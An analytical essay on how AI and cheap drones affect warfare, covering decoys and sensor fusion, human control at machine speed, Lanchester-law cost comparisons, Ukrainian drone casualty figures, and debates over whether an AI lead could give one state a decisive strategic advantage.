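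Burdette and colleagues at RAND argue that AI will also help the hider. Their report develops an idea from RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary first published by War on the Rocks, which called automated deception planners "fog of war machines". As ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains, software would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. It would also reveal some real forces on purpose, so that the enemy could not simply ignore whatever was easy to see.

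Suppose an army has 20 real launchers and 180 decoys, and each enemy sensor recognises 95% of the real launchers but mistakes 10% of the decoys for real ones. Each sensor would then identify, on average, 19 real launchers and 18 decoys as targets, so almost half of those targets would be fake.

| Situation | Real launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of flagged objects that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
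| No decoys, one sensor | 19 | 0 | 100% |
| 180 decoys, one sensor | 19 | 18 | 51% |
| 180 decoys, two sensors that must agree | 18 | 1.8 | 91% |
| The same, with decoys that fool each sensor half the time | 18 | 45 | 29% |

The numbers are invented, and the last two rows assume that the sensors make their mistakes independently. They still illustrate the central issue in the dispute, which is that a second kind of sensor exposes cheap decoys until the decoys are improved to fool it too. An inflatable tank may look real from above, but it also needs to be warm and reflect radar, and each addition costs money.

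The evidence on real decoys is mixed. Ukraine confused Russian forces with rudimentary ones in 2022, according to War on the Rocks. A 2022 RAND report examined a more sophisticated method, hiding objects from image-recognition software with patterns designed to exploit its flaws. It found that such attacks are hard to carry out in practice because the attacker must know so much about the software, and that combining different sensors reduces the threat further. But it also found that simpler methods of hiding are often cheaper and more effective.

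AI can also create decoys that exist only in pictures. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) discusses fake images of HIMARS rocket launchers, which could make an enemy think launchers are somewhere they aren't. This should work best on an enemy that relies on pictures from social media, and much less well on one that has its own satellites.

Even a complete view of the enemy's forces doesn't reveal what the enemy intends. At the battle of Cannae in 216 BC, the Romans could see virtually all of Hannibal's army. Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* describes how he arranged his troops to draw the Romans into attacking his centre, then surrounded them.

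An experiment with software called RAID found much the same difficulty. One team in a simulated battle made nine feints (false attacks). *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) reports that the software spotted four of them and the human staff three, too small a difference to show that either was better. Both missed most of the feints even though every unit was visible. Today's systems might do better, but commanders can also use them to plan feints.

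### What "NP-hard" does and doesn't mean here

According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team also argues that combining data from many sensors is *NP-hard*, and that no amount of computing power can therefore guarantee an answer in time. This is a much weaker result than a mathematical proof that the fog of war will last.

If two sensors each detect the same 20 vehicles, a computer must match each radar blip to a spot of heat. There are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways to pair them up, but a standard method finds the best pairing in a fraction of a second without trying them all. With a third sensor there are about 6 × 10<sup>36</sup> combinations, and finding the best one becomes NP-hard. A method that solved every such problem quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also solve a huge family of other problems quickly. Nobody has found a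 quick method for any of the hardest problems in that family. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

The NP-hardness result concerns the worst cases. If the 20 vehicles are far apart, each blip has only one plausible partner and the problem is easy. The finder can also accept a nearly optimal answer. Finding the shortest route for a delivery van is also NP-hard, but delivery companies manage well with slightly longer routes.

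A hider can make the problem harder by crowding vehicles and decoys together so that many combinations look plausible, so the worst case matters more in war than in delivering parcels. But the hider usually doesn't know the finder's method and can't count on producing a case that defeats it.

Burdette and colleagues argue more convincingly that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. If a decoy and a launcher look identical to every sensor, a computer with unlimited power can only guess which is which. That would remain true even if someone found a quick method for every NP-hard problem. To tell them apart, the finder needs a new kind of sensor, a closer look or a spy. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, argues that human spying will become more important as AI improves technical collection. The CIA has an obvious interest in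 that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the lesson of Cannae.

### Whether machine speed will push people out

Retired general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain use the word *hyperwar* for fighting that moves too fast for people to control. Chen Hanghui, of a Chinese army college, has written about a battlefield "singularity", after which commanders would have to hand most decisions to machines.

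Scharre describes how people might still set the goals of a war but gradually lose the ability to limit it or end it when they choose. Armed forces would first automate the situations in which shooting a split second earlier decides who survives. They would then use AI to coordinate more units than a person could. A commander who can direct only four units at once needs five levels of command to control about a thousand, whereas software might coordinate all thousand directly. If this won battles, rivals would have to copy it. Scharre calls this loss of control a dangerous possibility in the long run but thinks it unlikely in the near or even medium term.

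The argument is strongest where the attack is very fast, as in missile defence or cyberattacks. Warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980. The argument is weaker for strikes like those on Iran. Suppose staff take three hours to find and approve a target, and a cruise missile then takes an hour to reach it. Cutting the staff work to three minutes reduces the total from four hours to 63 minutes. Cutting it further to three seconds saves less than three minutes, so the extra speed is a poor reason to remove the person from the decision.

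The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay go further and argue that AI makes people more important. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they treat AI as a cheap source of prediction, meaning the use of available data to fill in missing information. A decision also needs judgement about what is worth achieving and which mistakes are worst. When one input becomes cheap, the inputs used alongside it become more valuable, so cheap prediction raises the value of human judgement.

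Take a site that the software thinks is military with probability *p*. Let *B* be the benefit of destroying it if the software is right, and *C* the harm if it turns out to be a school. A strike is worth making only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

A commander who thinks the harm of striking a wrong site is nine times the benefit of striking a right one will strike when *p*, the probability that the site is a real target, is above 0.90. One who thinks the harm is 99 times the benefit will wait until *p* is above 0.99. If the software lists 1,000 sites with a probability of 0.95 each, the first commander will strike them all and should expect about 50 to be wrong, while the second, given the same predictions, will strike none. The longer the list, the more strikes depend on how the commander weighs harm against benefit, which sensors can't measure.

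Goldfarb and Lindsay add that AI works best with plentiful data and clear aims, and that war often provides neither. They expect opponents to make this worse by corrupting the data. They therefore expect AI to do better at routine work, such as supply, than at strategy. War on the Rocks similarly argues that the hardest choices in planning campaigns concern priorities and risk, and that more analysis doesn't remove them.

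Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument has two weaknesses. A system that ranks targets already has value judgements built into it, whether or not anyone examined them. And the argument shows that human judgement is valuable, but not that armed forces will make time for it. The trainers behind Scarlet Dragon set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Feldstein warns that such short windows make it increasingly difficult to keep meaningful human control. Even if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right about what good decisions need, armed forces could still make bad ones because they fear being slow.

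### Why command is likely to stay divided

Burdette and colleagues think armed forces will keep *mission command*, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. They don't expect AI to concentrate command in a single headquarters or hand it to swarms that need no headquarters, because they think a lack of information limits command more than a lack of reasoning ability does. For example, a platoon may know that a bridge has collapsed, while headquarters knows that a ceasefire begins at noon. AI can help both reason better without giving either the information the other has.

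Better communications could narrow this gap, because a central AI might have as much information as the platoon if every unit could send everything it saw to headquarters. But jamming is worst near the front, and an enemy has a strong reason to attack a headquarters that everything depends on. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that Chinese plans to disrupt American decision networks make large central staffs vulnerable, and recommends smaller staffs that use AI.

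Armies may also use the same software differently for political reasons. According to RAND (2026), Communist Party control of China's armed forces slows decisions, and senior officers tend to micromanage. Chinese frontline units may gain autonomy "in name only". Better AI could make micromanagement easier by giving distant generals the impression that they can see everything.

### What can be forecast

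The direction of several effects seems fairly safe to forecast. AI will keep reducing the time and labour needed to search sensor data and prepare strikes. The searching side should gain most against targets that can't move, such as runways and bridges. As finding improves, armies will have more reason to spend on decoys. People will make more judgements in advance, as rules and thresholds, because they will have less time for each case. In 2021 the Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* predicted that AI's main use in fighting over the short to medium term would be to "find and fool", and that forecast has held up well so far.

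It is much harder to forecast whether detection or deception will have the advantage when a particular war begins, because that depends on which side improved last. In the table of launchers and decoys, the share of flagged targets that are real rises from 51% to 91% when the searching side improves, then falls to 29% when the hiding side does. How much control people keep may also depend on adaptation, since a single victory by a heavily automated force would put pressure on every other force to copy it.

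Armies can also be slow to adapt and lose many soldiers in the meantime. Scharre points out that attackers in the First World War faced about a hundred times as many shots per soldier as those in the Napoleonic wars, and that armies took three and a half years to find tactics that worked. Future armies may adapt faster with AI, but they can't practise against deceptions they have never seen. An army will keep its best decoys secret until it needs them, so peacetime exercises can't reliably show either side who is ahead.

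## Whether cheap autonomous weapons make existing forces matter less

The argument that cheap drones devalue tanks, warships and fighter jets relies on precise mass, the combination of large numbers, low cost and accuracy that Horowitz and Schwartz describe in War on the Rocks. Even the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, now build long-range attack drones from Iranian designs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says that the fighting in Ukraine, in the Red Sea and between Israel and Iran definitively shows that the character of warfare has changed.

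Accuracy greatly affects how many hits a given budget buys. Suppose, using invented figures, that $1 million buys either ten missiles that hit 80% of the time or a thousand unguided rockets that hit 0.5% of the time. The missiles would score 8 hits and the rockets 5. If cheap guidance raised the rockets' accuracy to 20% at the same price, they would score 200. A small weapon does less damage per hit, so the gain would be smaller against a bridge or a bunker. "Mass" has traditionally meant gathering an army at one decisive point, but an article from the Hoover Institution points out that cheap, precise weapons let an attacker apply it across a dispersed battlefield.

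### Lanchester's two laws

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of how numbers and quality trade off in battle. Suppose *A* expensive jets fight *B* cheap ones. Each expensive jet destroys *a* opponents per hour, and each cheap one destroys *b*. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Now follow the quantity *aA*². The square of a number changes at twice the number times the rate at which the number itself changes, so *aA*² falls at 2*aA* × *bB*, or 2*abAB*. The quantity *bB*² falls at 2*bB* × *aA*, which is the same. Since both fall equally fast, the gap between them never changes:

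*aA*² − *bB*² = constant

Under *Lanchester's square law*, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. The side with the greater strength at the start will still have aircraft when the other side has none. Doubling the number of aircraft doubles a force's fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets, while doubling the rate at which each aircraft destroys opponents only doubles the force's fire.

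The RAND study by Burdette and colleagues uses this law to compare quantity with quality. In the example that ScienceBlog reports, one air force has 300 superb fighters and the other has 950 simpler, cheaper ones, and each superb fighter is nine times as effective. The strengths are 9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950² = 902,500. The larger force wins with about 304 aircraft left, which is the square root of the difference.

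There is also a *linear law*, in which strength is effectiveness times the number of units, without squaring that number. Under this law the strengths are 2,700 and 950, so the better aircraft win easily and 194 of them survive.

The square law applies when every unit can find and aim at any opponent, and can switch to a new target as soon as it destroys one. The linear law applies instead to hand-to-hand fighting, where a soldier in the back row can't reach anyone, and to firing blindly into an area, where a larger force gives the enemy more to hit (MacKay 2005, *Lanchester combat models*).

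ScienceBlog describes the superb fighters as killing nine enemies for every one they lose. Taken literally, that is the linear law, under which 300 jets could destroy 2,700 opponents. Under the square law, they achieve nine to one only when the numbers are equal. Against 950 opponents, they start at 2.8 to one and average 2.2 to one over the battle. "Nine times better" could therefore mean that the 300 jets clearly defeat 950 opponents, as under the linear law, or that they are all destroyed, as under the square law.

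MacKay also considers a battle between a few strong units and many weak ones, in which the strong units easily find targets but the weak ones can't take advantage of their numbers. With RAND's figures, only about 229 of the cheap aircraft would remain by the time half the jets were lost. If the square law governed the rest of the battle, the jets would win with about 129 left.

Neither law accounts for limits on ammunition, which favour the side with cheaper aircraft. If each of the 300 jets carries six missiles and half the missiles hit, the jets can destroy at most 900 enemy aircraft before they have to return to rearm.

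Lanchester's square law fits one-way attack drones badly. Under that law, numbers carry extra weight because survivors keep shooting, but each of these drones can strike only once. If a thousand of them destroy 200 targets, two thousand destroy about 400. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, applies Lanchester's laws to Ukraine but also uses the salvo equations, which describe warships exchanging missiles. The salvo equations are probably a better fit for these drones, since missiles can also be used only once.

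Real battles don't follow the square law closely. MacKay reports that it fits data from the 1943 tank battle of Kursk poorly, and one analysis of a range of battles implies an exponent of about 0.7 instead of 2. He doesn't find this surprising, because the law describes constant, tactically blind slaughter, during which people are unlikely to keep good records. Battles with good records tend to be a series of small engagements.

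Lanchester meant his model to describe aerial combat, but the evidence there doesn't support it well either. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, fitted such models to daily flights and losses in 1940. Under the square law, German losses should depend on how many British fighters flew, but in the best fit they depended on how many German aircraft flew. Doubling the number of German aircraft raised German losses by about 87% and British losses by about 130%.

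*Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* (Horwood, MacKay and Price, 2014) compared several air campaigns, including the Falklands, and concluded that attack and defence work differently. A defender's concentration can be effective without large numbers if it deters several opponents at once. This is a problem for RAND's example, which assumes the two air forces differ only in number and quality.

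### What the cheaper force would cost

The example assumes 950 aircraft on one side and 300 on the other, but a government wants to know what it can get for the same money. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. On that estimate, 950 robots cost as much as 202 crewed jets, so the robotic side, which wins under the square law, also spends about a third less than the side with 300 crewed jets.

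The result depends heavily on the exponent. The next table shows how many cheap aircraft it takes to match 300 jets that are each nine times as effective, and what they cost compared with the jets.

| Exponent on numbers | Cheap aircraft needed | Cost compared with the jets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 900 | 64% |
| 1.5 | about 1,300 | 92% |
| 1 (linear law) | 2,700 | 191% |
| 0.7 (the fit to past battles) | about 6,900 | 491% |

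Mass is the better buy if the exponent is above about 1.4. RAND's 950 aircraft win only if the exponent is above 1.9, so the example holds only if real air combat follows the square law very closely. A larger force of robots would leave more room for error and could still be cheaper.

RAND's factor of nine and its price ratio come from different pairs of aircraft. The factor of nine is the estimated advantage of Germany's Me 262 jet over the American P-51D, a propeller aircraft, in 1945. The price ratio compares a modern robot with a modern crewed jet, and nobody has measured how those two would compare in combat. ScienceBlog also describes the 300 superior fighters as autonomous, so its example shows why a force might prefer cheap robots to expensive ones, but not whether robots should replace pilots.

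According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team treats a nine-to-one advantage as about the best either side could achieve against a sophisticated opponent. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* describes an earlier RAND analysis that assumed a 27-to-1 advantage, which the larger force still overcame. But under the square law, offsetting a 27-to-1 advantage requires 5.2 times as many aircraft. If each expensive aircraft costs 4.7 times as much as a cheap one, the cheap force would then cost about 11% more. The two forces would cost the same at an advantage of 4.7², or about 22 to 1.

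The price of robots can also rise, as the price of fighter aircraft has. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* puts the average F-35 at $140 million when it entered service in 2016, excluding research and upkeep. The secretary of the US Air Force expected its planned successor to cost $300 million, and the original plan was to buy only 200. If the robots' price doubled in the same way, matching the jets under the square law would cost 28% more than the jets. For this reason, RAND warns against loading robots with expensive extras. But an air force could store robots for years like missiles, without paying to keep pilots in training, so comparing purchase prices may understate the savings.

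Greater numbers can't make up for some kinds of quality. In a computer model of two swarms, *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that when the defenders' weapons fell short of a minimum range, the attacking swarm fought as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. The result applies only to that scenario, but a similar threshold could exist for real aircraft. Cheap fighters whose radar or missiles can't reach the enemy add little to a battle, however many there are.

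### What drones have done in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides far better evidence about cheap, accurate weapons than these models do. Ukraine's general staff put Russian losses in September 2026 at 46,230 killed or irrecoverably wounded. Drones accounted for 32,739 of them, or 71%, according to The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). By early December the total for the year had passed 320,000, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026).

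These are one side's figures, and outsiders cannot fully verify them. Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed hits and trade them for drones and other equipment, which gives them a reason to overclaim, but they must supply a video of each hit, which limits how much they can exaggerate. A NATO official put total Russian losses for the year at 455,000 (Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026)), and 320,000 is 70% of that. The agreement is encouraging, although NATO may rely partly on Ukrainian data. Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official, gave a range of 70% to 80% in May, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026).

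*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a higher figure from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister. That figure covers strikes, many of which hit vehicles, shelters or equipment instead of people, so it doesn't contradict the 70%.

Casualties from Ukrainian drones have risen much more slowly than the number of drones or strikes. Ukraine's procurement agency contracted for four times as many drones in 2026 as in 2025, according to Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026). UNIAN reports more than 257,000 verified strikes in October, nearly 2.5 times the number in January. Drones killed or seriously wounded almost 30,000 Russians in January and 27,829 in the first 25 days of October, a pace of about 34,500 for the whole month. At that pace, casualties rose by about 15% from January to October, and the number per hundred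 strikes fell from about 29 to 13.

Ukrainian pilots may have chosen to hit more equipment, or Russian soldiers may have become harder to find. Either way, the result looks nothing like a square law, under which drones should have become more effective together as their numbers grew.

Drones are still cheap to use. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drone warfare, put its average cost per Russian killed or wounded in the autumn at $1,050. It flew 435,700 strike missions and claimed 50,289 casualties, or nearly nine missions for each. It also reported only 82 of its own soldiers killed, but that number would be very misleading as a measure of Ukraine's losses because it leaves out the infantry in front of the drone pilots.

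This evidence is mostly about cheap precision and much less about autonomy. Scharre said in 2024 that most drones in Ukraine had remote pilots and depended completely on their radio links. AI guidance for the last part of the flight has since become common, though reliable counts of the drones using it are hard to find, and a person still usually chooses the target. As long as every attack needs a pilot, the number of trained crews limits how many drones can attack at once. Software that let one person launch fifty drones would remove that limit, but this has hardly been tested in the war so far.

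Countermeasures have changed the drones more than they have reduced their importance. Jammers can't affect fibre-optic drones, but the cable adds weight, takes up room that could hold explosive, and can snag or break. Nets over roads stop many drones of both kinds, but pilots can look for gaps, and an army can't cover all its forces with nets. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* invokes the "Red Queen effect", in which each side has to keep improving just to stay level. This helps explain why Ukraine bought so many more drones but got only slightly more from them.

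### Biddle's case for continuity

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in 2023 that new technology had not revolutionised the war in Ukraine. According to a summary from his own Saltzman Institute, the tools were often very new but the results mostly weren't. He thinks that how well an army uses its equipment often matters more than how new it is. He also argued that both sides had adapted in ways that greatly reduced the effect of new weapons, and that the outcomes resembled those of the world wars.

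Two Ukrainian offensives illustrate his point. In September 2022 Ukraine broke through thin Russian defences near Kharkiv and recovered thousands of square kilometres in days. In the summer of 2023 it attacked in the south with more drones and better Western equipment, but gained little against deep Russian minefields, trenches and reserves. Someone who knew only the technology would have expected the second offensive to do better.

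The best reply to Biddle comes from events since he wrote, when artillery still caused most of the casualties. By 2025, Foreign Affairs' *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* described a front where it was nearly impossible for either side to gather and manoeuvre forces. About 3,000 Ukrainians, only four per mile, operated reconnaissance drones around the clock along all 750 miles of the front, and they spotted troops forming up within minutes. (Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-wrote the essay, has backed a company that makes drones for Ukraine.) Biddle expects dispersal and concealment to blunt new weapons, but both armies have had years to practise these skills, and drones still kill or seriously wound about 30,000 Russians a month.

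This is strong evidence against the claim that adaptation has greatly reduced the effect of the new equipment. It is weaker evidence against his claim about outcomes, because drones may have changed how armies reach a stalemate without making stalemate any less likely. NATO says that Russia is accepting ever higher losses for ever smaller advances, which resembles the fighting of 1916.

It is also unclear how far the lesson applies to other wars. In another Foreign Affairs essay, the air power analyst Justin Bronk points out that neither side in Ukraine controls the air. Both lost many of their best units early on, and neither has been able to manoeuvre on a large scale since mid-2023. Small drones do especially well against infantry who creep forward through minefields. An air force that could bomb drone workshops, command posts and drone pilots might make small drones much less effective.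 But thousands of two-person drone teams in cellars might be very hard to bomb. Neither side in Ukraine has had enough control of the air to test this.

### Obsolete, more vulnerable or used differently

People who say that drones mean the end of the tank or the aircraft carrier often confuse three claims. A weapon is *obsolete* if something else does its job at least as well for less money. It is *more vulnerable* if an enemy can destroy it more easily. It is *used differently* if armed forces keep it but change what it does or where. Vulnerability alone doesn't make anything obsolete. For example, armies recruited millions more foot soldiers even after machine guns made them far more vulnerable.

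**Tanks** have lost the most importance. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in September 2026 that drones were hitting almost anything that moved within 20 kilometres of the front, and that Russia had largely stopped using tanks and other heavy equipment in assaults. A tank that drives close to the front would soon be seen and hit by a much cheaper weapon. Drones have also taken over many of the tank's tasks, such as destroying vehicles and firing on trenches.

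High losses are not new, though. Britain began the battle of Amiens in August 1918 with more than 400 fighting tanks, but breakdowns and enemy fire left only six ready for action on the fifth day. Tanks still became more important over the next 25 years.

Drones also can't do everything a tank does. An army that wants to move soldiers quickly across open ground under fire still needs armour, though nothing in Ukraine does that job well at present. If someone invents an affordable defence against small drones, the tank could recover much of its value. Until then, an army that expects to face many drones should buy fewer tanks and keep most of them well back, though an army whose enemy has few drones might reasonably decide otherwise.

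**Warships** have become more vulnerable near hostile coasts. Ukraine had almost no navy left after 2022, but it used explosive drone boats and missiles to sink several Russian ships and drive most of the Black Sea Fleet away from its main base in Crimea. Merchant ships could then sail from Odesa again. Drones were only part of the cause, since conventional anti-ship missiles sank the fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*. The Russian fleet lost control of the western Black Sea but kept firing cruise missiles at Ukraine from safer waters.

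In the Red Sea, the Houthis cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars, as War on the Rocks notes, but sank no American warship in 2024. The greater danger to a modern warship is running out of interceptors. Suppose it has 60, each with a 95% chance of destroying one drone. If 40 drones attack, two get through on average. If 100 attack, the ship destroys 57 on average and 43 get through, which is more than twenty times as many from an attack two and a half times as large.

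In *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments*, Hamilton and Ochmanek (2020) proposed a similar approach for American forces. The forces would replace lost drones faster than the enemy could shoot them down, until the enemy ran out of interceptor missiles. Their preliminary work suggested this was possible if the drones were cheap enough to build and launch.

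Ships are safer far from shore, where an attacker has to find a moving target and needs larger, more expensive drones to reach it. Navies also need something that can carry aircraft, hundreds of missiles or an army across an ocean, and small drones can't. Navies may spread these loads over a larger number of cheaper ships, some without crews, which would make the largest warships less important but wouldn't reduce the need for navies.

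**Crewed aircraft** are most vulnerable on the ground. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks smuggled close to Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including long-range bombers. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Even the lower figure is a large loss to inflict with drones that cost perhaps a few thousand dollars each, since Russia no longer makes some of these bombers. But the operation took about a year and a half to prepare and relied on surprise, and hangars and better guards would make it harder to repeat. The attack is much stronger evidence that Russia failed to protect its parked aircraft than that drones can do a bomber's job.

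In the air, the most likely change is in how pilots work. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes an American plan to field thousands of cheaper autonomous aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. CSIS says the US Air Force's leaders, whose culture centres on pilots, were stubbornly slow to adopt earlier drones, so the large increase in funding in 2024 was a real change. The Air Force still chose to develop a new crewed fighter in 2025. That choice could reflect the same culture, but it is also a sensible hedge while nobody knows how autonomous aircraft will cope with jamming and deception in a major air war.

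**Infantry** are both the most vulnerable force and the hardest to replace. CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* (2026) reports an estimate by Russian military bloggers that soldiers who reach certain parts of the front survive for an average of 20 to 35 minutes. This may be roughly right for assault troops in the worst places, but it can't be true of the whole front, because Russia would then lose all of its several hundred thousand troops in Ukraine in less than a day.

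In response, soldiers have changed how they fight. In a Reuters report cited by UNIAN, an officer from a Ukrainian drone unit said that infantry often act as observers and avoid direct combat, leaving the killing to drones. Their main task is now to occupy positions and stop the enemy from moving in.

Drones alone can make a village too dangerous to enter, but they can't easily search its cellars or hold it through a week of fog. Where Ukraine has had too few infantry, Russian soldiers have slipped between its positions in twos and threes, even under constant surveillance. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that Western countries have put too much faith in uncrewed systems because the idea suits their culture, and that future wars will still require large numbers of people. Ukraine's shortage of infantry supports this, as does Russia's failure to replace its losses in 2026 despite recruiting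 about 415,000 soldiers.

Robots may eventually hold ground too. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had taken a position and captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots, and Fedorov has called for an "Army of Robots". If machines could occupy positions, repair themselves and bring up their own supplies, infantry would become less necessary for the first time. But this was one position on a 750-mile front, and Ukraine's ground robots still need people nearby to launch, recover and repair them.

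## Whether far more capable AI could give one state a decisive advantage

Nobody expects cheap drones to disarm a nuclear power. For a lead in AI to give one state a decisive advantage, as the strong claim holds, four things would have to be true:

1. One state gains a large lead in AI.
2. The lead yields new weapons before rivals can copy them or respond.
3. Those weapons defeat the rivals' conventional forces.
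4. They also neutralise the rivals' *second-strike forces*, the nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate.

If rivals kept their second-strike forces, the leader could have the best army in the world and still lose its cities.

### Who makes the claim

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for "complete world domination". He applied the term to an AI project, or the AI itself, at least as much as to a state. His argument depended on how fast AI improved. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the first project to make that transition would probably complete it before any other project began. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably advance together.

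Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, applies the idea to states. He imagines billions of automated scientists doing a century of military research in less than ten years. His main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, where he puts the American-led coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against nuclear weapons, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself very quickly.

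Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take the danger just as seriously but expect rivals to intervene before any state secures a decisive advantage. They distinguish dominance below the nuclear level, for instance through cyberweapons and drones, from a *strategic monopoly*, in which rivals can no longer retaliate at all. A state that saw another nearing such a monopoly would, they argue, sabotage the project with spies or cyberattacks, or as a last resort bomb its data centres. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

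### How much a lead is worth

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published some evidence on the gap between American and Chinese AI. In July 2026 it reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got as far through a simulated cyberattack as Claude Opus 4.5, an American model less than seven months older. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at such attacks. These tests cover one skill, and either country may have better unreleased models.

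Suppose the United States leads China by seven months, and AI then makes American research ten times faster, the equivalent of a century of progress in a decade. In the seven months before China gets the same speed-up, the United States makes 70 months of ordinary progress, which extends its lead to nearly six years. That would matter a great deal in a war, but it is well short of the 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War comparison. A lead of 20 to 30 years would require a head start of two to three years at ten times the speed, or a seven-month head start with research 34 to 51 times faster.

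The calculation leaves out theft. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2024 that weak security at American laboratories could let China steal the key algorithms or a finished model. Rendall and colleagues note that some writers expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Soviet spies had detailed information about the American atomic bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test one until 1949 because it also needed uranium and reactors. A thief with enough chips, however, could run a stolen AI model the same day.

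The difference between the two sides might then be whether they have enough chips. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster, but they don't claim to know. They say there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* similarly warns that two countries could have equally good models and still have very unequal economies. Copying would therefore shrink a lead but might not end it.

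Sabotage is harder to assess because it depends on knowing when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that a country could not hide a superintelligence project, because rivals would notice its electricity use and its researchers' movements. An article on superintelligence and nuclear deterrence from the Modern War Institute is more doubtful about detection. British and American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust, but nothing comparable would reveal that an AI had begun to improve itself. Rivals could judge a project's size from its electricity use, but not how close it was to success.

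A project might also become hard to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if data centres could resist hacking and other covert attacks, missile strikes would be the only threat left. A rival would then have to accept the lead or risk a war over it.

### Turning ideas into weapons

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The nuclear monopoly did not let the United States impose its will, partly because it could not yet produce many bombs.

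James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes a broader version of this point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Although an AGI might have a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, agree on thousands of small decisions despite wanting different things, and teach an army to use the result. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains may go to whoever uses AGI to make arms production far more efficient, and he thinks this depends more on how well a society and its government work than on the AI.

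Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories and that the economy might grow by tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy becomes 2.2 times as large in three years but only 17% larger in seven months. This answer is therefore good only if the lead lasts for years rather than months.

Testing takes time too. A superintelligence could do much of it in simulation, but a simulation of an enemy's defences is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of them. Weapons made entirely of software still need testing but don't need factories, so a short lead would be most dangerous in cyberattack.

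### What a better army could and couldn't do

An army with weapons decades ahead of its opponent's would probably win a conventional war, though the Gulf War makes this look more certain than it is. Stephen Biddle argued in the 1990s that the coalition's technology worked so well partly because Iraqi troops made mistakes that a more skilled army would have avoided. Fearon guesses that once several states have AGI, defenders will benefit more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground under much more accurate fire. He accepts that an early adopter might still seize some territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones.

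The bigger problem with the comparison is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 7% of the American population and a tiny economy. Fearon notes that before 1945 such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to make North Korea give up its own.

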